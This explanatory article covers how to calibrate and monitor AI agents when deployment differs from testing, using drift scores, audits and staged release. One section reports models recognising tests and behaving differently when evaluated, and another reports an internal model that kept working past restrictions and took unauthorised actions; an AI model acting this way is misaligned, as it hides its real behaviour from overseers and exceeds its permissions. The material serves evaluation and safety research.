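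Even a familiar tool can behave differently in calibration, for example when a test version never times out. Williams and colleagues measured the effect of such differences by giving GPT-5.4 conversations from its own release in their test environment. The requests then matched real use, so any remaining error came from the environment. The environment was the main cause of error for the misbehaviours with the largest forecast errors. With a perfect test environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind ChatGPT.

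Williams and colleagues also had a second language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to say which was real. At first it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A developer with a brand-new payment tool has no past sessions or responses to give the simulator, so the simulator would be least reliable for the tool she needs it to simulate. Williams and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do.

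### A drift score that reads only the requests

Opoku and Banahene warn that their drift bound is less useful when the numbers describing each run leave out an important source of failure, or when the system has moved into a new regime. The transfer tool creates both problems if those numbers come only from the customer's message.

Suppose the developer describes each run by two numbers: whether the request is a dispute (1 if it is, 0 if not) and the request's length in hundreds of words. Over the calibration runs, these average 0.10 and 0.31. After the shop adds the transfer tool, customers write the same messages as before, because few of them mention an expired card. The averages don't change, so the drift score, which is the distance between the old and new averages, is zero. Because the score depends only on the requests, it would still be zero if every transfer went to the wrong account.

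Adding a third number, equal to 1 when a run uses the transfer tool and 0 otherwise, raises the drift score only slightly. If 5% of runs use the tool, the average of this number rises from 0 to 0.05, and so does the drift score. The new tool is much easier to detect by checking runs individually, because the number is 1 in any run that uses it.

The effective sample size may give no warning at all. Opoku and Banahene weight calibration runs by their similarity to the current run. If distances add up across the numbers, a transfer run is one unit further from every calibration run than it would otherwise be. Writing $d_i$ for the distance without the third number,

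$$w_i = \frac{e^{-(d_i+1)/h}}{\sum_k e^{-(d_k+1)/h}} = \frac{e^{-d_i/h}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k/h}}.$$

The extra unit cancels, so the weights and the effective sample size are the same as for a card refund. The developer could see an effective sample size of 200 for a tool she has no data on.

Opoku and Banahene's experiments give some idea of how a score based only on the request performs. In one stress test, where the later tasks also used tools more often, accepted failures made up 16.2% of runs under a request-only threshold, about twice the 8% target, compared with 6.6% under a fixed threshold on the whole-run score. But in another version of this test, the request-only rule met the target with 5.0%, and averaged 5.1% over 20 repetitions. A request score can work when the requests change along with the tools, as they did here. None of these tests added a tool that was missing from calibration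 while keeping the requests the same.

### Benchmarks compared with usage logs

New tools are easy to list, but missing requests are harder to identify. If a developer takes her calibration tasks from a public benchmark, any requests missing from the benchmark will also be missing from her calibration runs. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RealClawBench*, compared several benchmarks with 76,155 real sessions of OpenClaw, an agent that developers use to edit files, run commands and call other tools. They sorted tasks and sessions into the same categories and calculated the total variation distance between each benchmark and the real sessions.

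| Benchmark | Tasks | Distance from real sessions |
|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | Reconstructed OpenClaw sessions | 0.27 |
| SWE-bench | Resolving reported software issues | 0.80 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Working on the command line | 0.97 |
| WebArena | Using websites | 1.00 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 1.00 |

A distance of 1.00 means the benchmark and the sessions share no category. Lv and colleagues stress that they designed the categories for OpenClaw, so the figure doesn't show that WebArena is unrealistic for other agents. Sorting runs into categories cannot increase the distance, so complete runs from SWE-bench are at least 0.80 away from OpenClaw sessions. If a developer calibrated on SWE-bench for 90% coverage, the total variation bound for complete runs would guarantee at most about 10% coverage on OpenClaw sessions. Actual coverage could be much higher, since only the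 scores, not the complete runs, have to match.

Building a benchmark from real sessions brings it closer to deployment, but filtering those sessions excludes some kinds of task. Lv and colleagues needed tasks that a program could check, so they removed those that called for subjective or aesthetic judgement. They also removed tasks that relied on private services they couldn't imitate. Of the 76,155 sessions, 5,260 remained after cleaning, quality screening and a check that each task could be scored, and the final benchmark has 281 tasks. The filtering hardly changed the mix of task types, the number of user turns or the use of tools, so a comparison based on those features would show almost no drift, even though failures on the removed tasks can't appear in the benchmark.

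*K-Bench* (2026), by contrast, keeps real requests to scientific agents as they arrived and has judges score the results. This preserves the mix of requests but makes the scores depend entirely on the judges. Anyone collecting calibration runs faces a similar trade-off, because every calibration run needs a label. If reviewers skip the cases they find hard to judge, the calibration runs will lack cases that still occur in deployment.

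Coding assistants show a similar mismatch. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) analysed 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used an agent in JetBrains programming tools. New features and bug fixes made up 93.8% of the tasks in the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro but only about 45% of the engineers' messages. The other messages included requests to explain code, plan a change, review work or run something. The benchmark gives the agent one detailed description, but in a third of the real sessions the user sent at least three messages, often switching between kinds of task. Three public collections of coding sessions differed from the JetBrains data and from one another, so no single mix of requests would suit every product.

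A change in how requests arrive may not change how often the agent fails. Slinko and colleagues split each of 700 benchmark tasks into three successive messages and ran four models on both versions. Splitting roughly doubled the cost but didn't consistently change the share of tasks solved. The differences were mostly about as large as those between repeated runs, though with only three runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Splitting could still affect a threshold if it adds risky steps, because a product score rises with each one even when the outcome is the same.

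### Calibrators on unseen benchmarks

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* tests this more directly by training a calibrator on one benchmark and applying it to another. The calibrator uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own words during a run to estimate the chance that the run succeeded. The paper measures the average gap between estimated and actual success rates.

When trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and applied to the harder HLE, the researchers' calibrator had a gap of about 0.50, compared with 0.03 when trained on HLE itself. The transferred calibrator still ranked runs just as well, giving a successful run a higher estimate than a failed one 64.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the calibrator trained on HLE.

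A conformal threshold only requires a score that ranks runs, but its value is fixed using the old benchmark. If an estimate of 70% meant a 70% success rate on the old benchmark and 20% on the new one, a rule that accepts runs above 70% would accept many more failures, even if better runs still scored higher. The developer could keep the score, but she would need labelled runs from the new benchmark to set a new threshold.

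Transfer also failed between MMLU-Pro and HLE, where a drift score might not have detected a problem because the two benchmarks lie close together in the paper's two-dimensional map of the features. Such maps can distort distances, so this is only suggestive. Transfer from MMLU-Pro to StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions on different subjects, worked better than training on StrategyQA directly, with a gap of 0.028 compared with 0.055. The paper attributes this result to both benchmarks having short, fixed answers.

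Training on a wider range of tasks reduced the gap on unfamiliar ones. A calibrator trained on seven benchmarks had a gap of 0.118 on GAIA, a set of tool-using tasks it had never seen. The gap was 0.142 for a calibrator trained on GAIA and about 0.26 for calibrators trained on a single domain. The seven-benchmark calibrator was slightly worse than the GAIA-trained one at ranking GAIA runs. The result is encouraging for developers who can't predict their users' requests, but it comes from only one unseen benchmark.

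### Runs that look like tests

Test runs can also differ from real ones in ways a model can recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete runs and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

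These figures are strong evidence that complete test runs are not exchangeable with real ones, since this detector would pick out one real run shuffled among 99 tests far more often than the 1% expected by chance. They also imply that the total variation distance between these tests and real conversations is at least about $0.989 - 0.054 = 0.935$.

The guarantee can still hold, as it did for requests in English and Spanish. The difference matters if the agent changes its behavior when a run looks like a test.

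Suppose the refund agent fails on 10% of ordinary runs. A quarter of the 199 calibration runs look like tests, and in those the agent checks every page twice and never fails. About 15 of the 199 runs then fail, which is just low enough for the developer to accept every run under an 8% target. If no customer's request looks like a test, 10% of the runs she accepts after release will fail.

Some evidence suggests that models act on this kind of recognition. In tests of whether GPT-5.2 would scheme or cheat, its written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Williams and colleagues also found that an automated monitor judged such reasoning to have affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in their simulated conversations. That judgement is based on what the model wrote, so it may miss cases where the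 model didn't mention the evaluation, and it doesn't measure how much the failure rate changed.

Using real requests removes most of the clues that a model is being tested. In the simulated conversations, all three of the study's measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. Sampling calibration requests from live traffic would therefore also make the runs harder to recognize as tests, but only if the tools and the rest of the environment look real.

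### Failures that surfaced in internal use

A developer may not know what her tests leave out until people start using the agent. *OpenAI's Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not shown. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept working on its task and sometimes took actions that nobody had authorised.

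The earlier tests missed what an agent's persistence over a long run could lead to. Controls that judged one action at a time could also miss a sequence of acceptable-looking steps that led to a result nobody would have approved. Scoring a run by its worst step has the same problem, because the score stays low if every step looks harmless.

Calibration runs can easily be the wrong length. Lv and colleagues stop every benchmark run after ten minutes, which is a reasonable way to limit costs. But a failure that takes two hours to develop can't appear in a ten-minute run, however many of them are collected.

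OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained it to follow instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. This is the company's own account and gives no failure rates. Replaying known incidents also tests only for failures people have already found, so it can't show how many others remain.

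### Why calibrate anyway?

Most failures after a release may still be of kinds the developer has seen before. Across the four GPT-5 releases, Williams and colleagues knew of only one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT, the calculator hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1. The no-change forecast also did well for GPT-5.4, which shows that many known misbehaviours return at similar rates. OpenAI found that when a model improved on tests based on past incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. This evidence is limited because an audit finds common failures more easily than rare ones, and the ChatGPT data excluded coding agents and conversations with attached files.

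A bound on known failures can also form part of a bound on all failures. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of deployment runs involves something that calibration could not have produced, and the other runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. In the worst case, the system accepts all the unfamiliar runs and they all fail, so

$$\text{expected accepted-run loss} \le (1-\varepsilon)\,\alpha + \varepsilon.$$

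If 5% of runs use the transfer tool and the target is 8%, the limit is $0.95 \times 8\% + 5\% = 12.6\%$. If the developer sends every transfer to a person before the money moves, the second term disappears and the limit is 7.6%. To do this, she needs to know which runs use the tool, but not how often transfers fail. She also needs to check that the remaining runs resemble the calibration runs, because customers with expired cards may differ from the rest in other ways.

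This works for a new tool because the log records when the agent calls it. A failure that develops only in long runs is harder to handle unless the developer also sends a person every run longer than those in the calibration set. For an unfamiliar request that no rule picks out, she doesn't know $\varepsilon$. She can't get it from the Good-Turing estimate, which covers only new failures from the population she has already sampled.

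## Noticing a mismatch and renewing the calibration runs

After release, the developer has a complete record of every deployment run, but someone has to check the runs before she knows which ones failed. The quickest ways to notice a mismatch therefore don't use failure labels.

### A classifier that guesses the source

If calibration and deployment runs are exchangeable, nobody can tell them apart better than by chance. The developer can test this with a classifier.

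1. Take 200 calibration runs and 200 deployment runs, and mark each with its source.
2. Train the classifier on half of each group to guess the source.
3. Count its correct guesses on the other 200 runs.
4. Shuffle the source marks of those 200 runs 999 times, and count the correct guesses after each shuffle.

The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles that do at least as well as the real marks) / 1,000. Under exchangeability, the real marks are equivalent to another random shuffle, so the chance of a p-value of 5% or less is at most 5%. With 200 held-out runs, rejecting exchangeability requires about 57% of the guesses to be correct.

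The classifier's accuracy also gives a lower bound on the difference. With equal numbers from each source, no classifier can have an expected accuracy above $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, where TV is the total variation distance between the sources. A long-run accuracy of 57% therefore implies a TV of at least 0.14.

A classifier that uses complete records may detect a harmless difference, such as a new date format. One that uses only run scores tests what coverage depends on, so it makes sense to run both. Neither would detect a change in refund policy if the help pages stayed the same, because only the failure labels would change.

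Repeating the test also produces false alarms. A developer who runs it every week at the 5% level should expect two or three a year even if nothing changes.

### Betting against exchangeability

Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, allow her to check after every run. Each new run gets a number between 0 and 1 from its rank among the $n$ runs so far, including itself:

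$$u_n = \frac{\#\{\text{higher scores}\} + U \cdot \#\{\text{equal scores}\}}{n},$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the runs are exchangeable, these numbers are uniform and independent of one another.

The developer then places imaginary bets, starting with €1. One simple bet multiplies her money by 1.5 if the new score is in the upper half and by 0.5 if it is in the lower half. Under exchangeability this is a fair game, and by Ville's inequality the chance that a fair game ever turns €1 into €$1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. If she raises the alarm at €100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the agent runs and however often she checks.

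Suppose a search tool deteriorates and four in five new scores land in the upper half. Her money typically grows by about 20% per run and reaches €100 after 25 runs. But if she has already bet on 100 ordinary runs, with scores split evenly between the halves, she has less than a millionth of a euro left and would need about 100 runs to detect the same change. She can avoid this long delay by dividing the euro into 52 equal parts and starting to bet with one part each week. A part that starts just before the change has to grow 5,200-fold to reach €100, which takes about 46 runs. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because a mixture of fair games is fair.

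This bet doesn't detect a fall in the scores, which can be more dangerous than a rise. If a new model reports higher confidence without being more accurate, risk scores drop and more bad refunds pass. She can bet on both directions by putting half her money on each. Even then, she has limited time to notice a lasting change, because the new runs join the comparison, and after a few thousand of them each run is ranked mostly against other runs from after the change.

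### Empty prediction sets

For methods that produce a set of plausible labels, the size of the set is another signal of mismatch. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, from August 2026, shows that this signal can be strong. Its agents first sort network traffic into five categories, then name the variant of any attack. At the first step, the prediction set contains every category whose score is at or below the threshold, so it can be empty.

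An empty set can't contain the right category, so it counts as a coverage error. The error level for this step is 5%, so exchangeability keeps the average rate of empty sets at or below 5%. On familiar traffic, almost every set contained exactly one category, and about 4% were empty.

The study then calibrated six language models on one dataset and applied them to another, in both directions. In all 12 settings, 96% to 100% of the 2,000 prediction sets were empty, and none contained the right category. Gemma-2 9B's first choice was still right for 78% of the traffic in one direction, but the thresholds required near-certainty. In one setting, Qwen-3 32B's sets included only categories to which it gave a probability of at least 98.8%, and it never gave the right one more than 86.6%.

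A developer can use the number of empty sets as a test with a known false-alarm rate. With 500 calibration cases and a 5% error level, the chance of 13 or more coverage errors in the next 100 cases is below 1% if all the cases are exchangeable. Every empty set is a coverage error, so 13 empty sets in 100 cases would be good grounds for an alarm. The study found at least 95 per 100 on average.

The two datasets have different attack variants, so the experiment covered only the first step and doesn't show how whole runs behave. Moving to another network's traffic is also a drastic change. Checking set size wouldn't detect a model that becomes confidently wrong, because each set would still contain one label. In one of the 12 settings, about 4% of the sets were not empty, and all of those were wrong.

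The refund agent has no label sets, but the share of runs above its threshold can serve the same purpose. A sharp fall in that share deserves as much attention as a rise.

### An alarm that needs the loss

Opoku and Banahene also use betting in ToolChain-CRC, but their alarm bets directly on failures. If $R_s$ is the loss at step or run $s$ and $\alpha$ is the target, the accumulated evidence is

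$$M_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \exp\{\eta_s (R_s - \alpha) - \psi_s\}.$$

Here $\eta_s$ is the size of the bet, and the term $\psi_s$ keeps the average of each factor at or below 1 while the risk is acceptable. The developer sets $\eta_s$ and $\psi_s$ before seeing the outcome. The alarm goes off when $M_t$ reaches $1/\delta$. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ever happens while the risk stays acceptable is at most $\delta$.

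With a target of 8%, a bet of size 1 and the smallest valid charge, each accepted failure multiplies the evidence by 2.39, and every other run multiplies it by 0.88. With $\delta = 5\%$, the alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 20. If the loss jumps to 20%, this typically takes about 42 runs. If the loss rises only to 12%, the evidence tends to shrink, and the alarm probably won't go off. A bet of 0.45 would catch the smaller rise, but only after about 310 runs.

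"Acceptable" is stricter here than in conformal risk control. The expected loss must be at most 8% at each step, given everything observed so far, whereas conformal risk control limits only the average loss over calibration sets. A developer with an unlucky calibration set may have a true loss of 9%, so the alarm may eventually go off even though nothing has changed since calibration. The alarm would still be correct, because the loss is above 8%.

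The larger difficulty is that the developer usually doesn't know $R_s$ in time. Opoku and Banahene suggest checking the alarm after each search or tool call, but the loss depends on the failure label, which usually comes after the run. An automatic validator can supply some labels immediately, for instance by comparing the refund with the price on the order, but it can check whether the agent applied the right policy only if someone has given it that policy.

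Replacing the loss with the run score doesn't solve this. The kettle refund scored 0.316, and with a bet of size 1, seventeen accepted runs with that score would set off the alarm even if every refund were correct. The experiments with ToolChain-CRC measure accepted failures and interventions, so they give no evidence on how quickly the alarm detects a rise in failures.

### When no alarm goes off

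A lack of alarms from these detectors is weak evidence that the calibration runs represent deployment. A change that affects 1% of runs raises the source classifier's best possible accuracy from 50% to 50.5%, below the 57% needed to reject. But if all those runs are wrong refunds and the system accepts them, they add one percentage point to the accepted-run loss.

More data would help detect small changes, but not changes that the records don't capture. The classifier's accuracy gives only a lower limit on the distance between two populations, because a better classifier or a more detailed record might separate them better.

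To argue that the threshold still works, the developer has to label some deployment runs.

### Random audits

She can pick one run in ten at random, before seeing its score, and have a person check it from start to finish. If the system rejected the run, its accepted-run loss is zero, so nobody needs to check it for this purpose. The alarm can also use the audited runs, though at this audit rate it would take about 3,100 deployment runs to detect a rise from 8% to 12%.

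In *Conformal Tradeoffs*, Zwart (2026) similarly recommends that the developer set the threshold on one labelled sample and measure its performance on a separate one. If the runs are independent, the number of accepted failures in the second sample has a binomial distribution, so she can calculate exact confidence limits. If 15 of 300 audited runs are accepted failures, the estimated loss is 5%, with a 95% upper limit of about 7.6%. She can also use the second sample to estimate how many runs go to a person, which the coverage guarantee alone doesn't determine.

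If the audit shows that the loss is too high, the audited runs can become the new calibration set. They then can't serve as an independent check of the new threshold, so auditing needs to continue on new runs.

Recalibrating only on the runs that people have already reviewed saves this work but sets the threshold too high, because those runs all scored above the old threshold. A 90% coverage threshold flags about 10% of runs. A new threshold calibrated on those alone flags only 10% of them, or 1% of all runs. Doing the same again raises the threshold further and reduces this to 0.1%, even though neither the agent nor its users have changed.

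Treating accepted runs as successes because nobody complained creates a different bias. Suppose that, out of 1,000 runs, the system accepted 800, of which 80 failed, and flagged 200, of which 60 failed. The true loss, meaning accepted failures as a share of all runs, is 8%. If the developer records the 80 accepted failures as successes, she sees only 60 failures, and conformal risk control with an 8% target allows up to 79 accepted failures. She would then accept every run, and the true loss would rise to 14%.

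A random tenth of all 1,000 runs avoids both biases. It contains about 80 accepted runs and 20 flagged ones, and people have already reviewed the flagged ones. She can use the other 180 flagged runs to study failures, but shouldn't add them to the calibration set without weights. With the correct weights, they would raise the effective sample size only from 100 to about 122, so she loses little by leaving them out.

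Runs that a safeguard stopped early have no final outcome to label. For the random sample, the agent can instead finish its work while a person holds back the payment. Otherwise the new calibration set will lack the runs the developer needs to judge whether a looser threshold would be safe.

### Staged release

A developer can also limit the damage from a mismatch by releasing the agent to 1% of customers first, then 10%, and then everyone. At the first stage, people can review every run before any money moves. Their reviews give her a label for every run, whatever its score, and she can calibrate on these labeled runs before the second stage.

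She should choose the first customers at random, because employees and volunteers may write clearer requests than other customers. If the agent remembers its users, she should assign whole customers to a stage instead of single runs.

The number of runs in a stage limits which failures it can reveal. A failure that affects one run in 200 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 600 independent runs. Some failures appear only at large scale, such as when thousands of agents overload the payment service. Fraudsters may also ignore an agent until enough shops use it. The later stages therefore need audits as well.

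### What to renew after a change

Some changes justify recalibrating without waiting for a detector. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for requalifying an agent after a change of model, tool or user context. The paper uses "calibration" to mean checking and adapting the agent until it meets the requirements of its new setting, not choosing a threshold, but its record-keeping is useful for thresholds too. The records cover the versions of the model, tools, data, requirements and checking method, along with settings such as how the model samples its words. If any of these later changes, the old evidence may no longer apply.

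How much the developer has to replace depends on what changed.

| Change | What she can reuse | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model or instructions | Requests | New runs and labels |
| Tool | Requests | New runs and labels, plus requests that call for any new function |
| User group | Existing runs, for existing users | Requests, runs and labels from the new group |
| Labelling standard | Requests and runs | New labels |

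Rerunning old requests on a new agent needs a control, because an unchanged agent can also give different results. Liu and colleagues cite Liu and Han's comparison of seven models in three coding harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). On a set of hard tasks, the median share of results that flipped between pass and fail was 13% both when the harness changed and when nothing changed. A developer who finds 13 flips in 100 tasks after an update should run the old version twice before attributing them to the update.

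Liu and colleagues also keep separate labels for a check that passed, one that failed, one with insufficient evidence, and one that nobody ran, and they count only the first as a pass. The distinction matters because missing results are rarely a random selection. In one of their tests, usage quotas interrupted 132 of 171 attempts. A developer who dropped those attempts would calibrate on the remaining 39, which may have been shorter or easier than the rest. The whole procedure is still a proposal, and Liu and colleagues say their results don't yet establish its benefit.

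### The cost of separate thresholds

Separate thresholds for each type of request become expensive when the error level is low. With $k$ accepted failures among $n$ calibration runs, conformal risk control requires

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{k+1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

Even with no failures, an error level of 5% requires at least 19 calibration runs per type, and an error level of 0.1% requires at least 999.

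| Error level | Runs per type, no accepted failures | Runs per type, one accepted failure | Total for 12 types, no accepted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 39 | 228 |
| 1% | 99 | 199 | 1,188 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,999 | 11,988 |

These are the smallest numbers for which the method can accept anything, and they give little assurance about the one calibration set the developer has. After 19 independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 14.6%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, she needs 59 independent failure-free runs, and for 0.1% she needs 2,995.

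In *When Should a World Model Move?*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a forecasting method that either follows a model's forecast or assumes that nothing will change. It follows the forecast for a group of cases only if calibration data show, with high confidence, that doing so reduces the group's average loss. When they divided 2,674 series of monthly demand for car parts into two groups, both passed. When they divided the same series into four or eight groups, none passed. On a loss scale from 0 to 1, the average improvement a group needed to pass rose from 0.07 with two groups to 0.11 with four and 0.17 with eight. They also refitted the forecasts for each grouping, which changed the improvements, so smaller groups explain only part of the result.

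For most agents, a few broad types with enough runs will probably work better than many narrow ones. People can handle the rare types until enough labels accumulate.

### Claiming less

A developer can also restrict the guarantee to a population it can sample well. Zwart does this in a study of how well molecules dissolve in water. The intended use concerned fat-soluble molecules, so Zwart kept only calibration molecules above a fixed cut-off on a standard measure of fat solubility. That left 319 molecules, of which 53 were soluble in water. Zwart assumes exchangeability only among molecules above the cut-off and makes no claim about the rest. The restricted sample matched the intended use more closely, but its smaller size widened the ranges of likely results.

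For the refund agent, the developer might limit automatic acceptance to card refunds under €100 and send everything else to a person. She can't base these limits on how well the results turn out. The restriction also doesn't correct for changes within the chosen population, so if customers start sending a new kind of request for small card refunds, the calibration runs may be out of date again.

### What a calibration report should state

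Xu and colleagues list three things for each of their experiments: the calibration unit, how they split the data, and what has to hold for the calibration and deployment populations to match. In the car-parts experiment, for instance, the unit is one 12-month block per series, the test block is the following 12 months of the same series, and the match depends on the improvement staying stable over time. A reader can see from this exactly which assumption to question. Opoku and Banahene ask for several other figures, including the share of runs that the system stops. Together with the proposals from Zwart and from Liu and colleagues, this suggests that a calibration report for an agent should state:

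- the calibration unit, such as a run, a user or a repository, with the number of units and of runs in each;
- how the developer selected and split the units, and how many runs she excluded or couldn't label;
- the population that the guarantee covers, and the reasons to expect deployment runs to match it;
- the versions of the model, instructions, tools, data, scoring rule and labelling standard, with dates;
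- the exact loss, the target, the threshold, and the number of calibration failures for each type of request;
- results from a separate random audit, with confidence limits, for accepted failures as a share of all runs and of accepted runs, and for the share of runs sent to a person;
- the detectors in use, their false-alarm rates, and the changes they would miss;
- the changes that require new calibration runs, and any required checks that nobody has carried out.
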